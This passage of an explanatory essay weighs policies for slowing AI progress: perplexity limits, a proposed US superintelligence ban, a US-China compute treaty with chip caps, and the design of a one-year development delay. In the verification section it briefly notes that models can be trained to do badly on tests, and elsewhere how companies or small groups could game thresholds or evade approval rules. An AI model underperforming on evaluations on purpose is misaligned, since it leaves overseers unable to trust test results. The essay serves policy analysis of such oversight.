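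Even if developers honestly followed a limit on loss, it would leave room for progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

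Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They would add a limit on new training methods, because otherwise companies would store up improvements and use them all at once when the limit rose. They also think a flawed standard that companies can amend is better than none. That seems right as long as nobody mistakes it for a complete standard.

### A ban and a treaty

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because its sponsors see the matter as urgent, they would stop development first and build the institutions to govern it afterwards.

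The list of precursor traits is sensible, since a law that took effect only once superintelligence existed would be useless. But a broad list could cover AI that people already use. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in Reason, makes this objection. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to pass but would still need to define recursive self-improvement, because companies have used AI for years in small ways that speed up their own work.

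An American law would not stop AI development in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from or steal. This could lengthen the six months somewhat, but it would not replace an international agreement.

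The treaty that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has the most detailed answers to the five questions. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. Members would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. The halt might last decades, until people knew how to build superintelligence safely.

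The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, long enough for inspectors to have a good chance of finding them. But they would reach 10²² in about a week, so small groups could easily avoid the approval rule.

A fixed limit on calculations also becomes less strict over time, because better methods get more capability out of each calculation. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a training run at the limit would, after three years, match one that previously needed 27 times as much computing power. The treaty would therefore restrict research on such methods too. A limit based on pretraining loss has an advantage here, because loss falls when methods improve, even if computing power stays the same.

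The ban would go much further than the one-year delay. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing power to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another at that scale.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but they treat urgency as a reason to draft the text early. If a disaster or an alarming discovery persuades leaders to act, negotiators will need measures they can adopt quickly and will have little time to invent ways of counting chips. In September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week that 22 countries declared it must stay under human control. The White House has already made a very small start by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

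### The five questions for the one-year delay

The one-year delay has a clear length, but its trigger still has to be defined. The law could start the delay on a fixed date. A date is easy to verify but isn't tied to the level of danger, so legislators would have to explain why they chose this year. They could instead pass the law now and have the delay begin when outside evaluators find that AI leads, for example, half of a company's research. That trigger would adjust to events, but a company close to the threshold would have an incentive to measure AI's share in a way that kept it below half.

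Verification depends on what "more capable than today's" means. Pretraining loss wouldn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, a limit on computing power wouldn't prevent gains from better methods, and companies can train models to do badly on a test. Evaluators should therefore check pretraining loss, computing power and test scores, and investigate if any of them changes. They would also need to see how each company divides its computing power, because a company could avoid testing by not reporting a training run.

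The law could end the delay after a year but let a company apply to resume training sooner if outside evaluators confirmed that it had reached a standard set in advance. The expiry date would prevent a delay that might otherwise never end, and the chance to resume early would give the company a reason to finish its safety work sooner.

How the time is used matters most, as the AI Futures Project's estimate shows. A year-long ban on pretraining alone would delay dangerous capabilities by only about three weeks if the six-week ratio held throughout. The ratio probably would not hold that long, because companies would run out of ways to improve old models. The proposed delay also covers later stages of training, so it would gain more time. But researchers could still develop better methods during the delay and use them when it ended. To gain most of a year, legislators would probably also have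 to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, and let them use the rest for safety research and running existing models.
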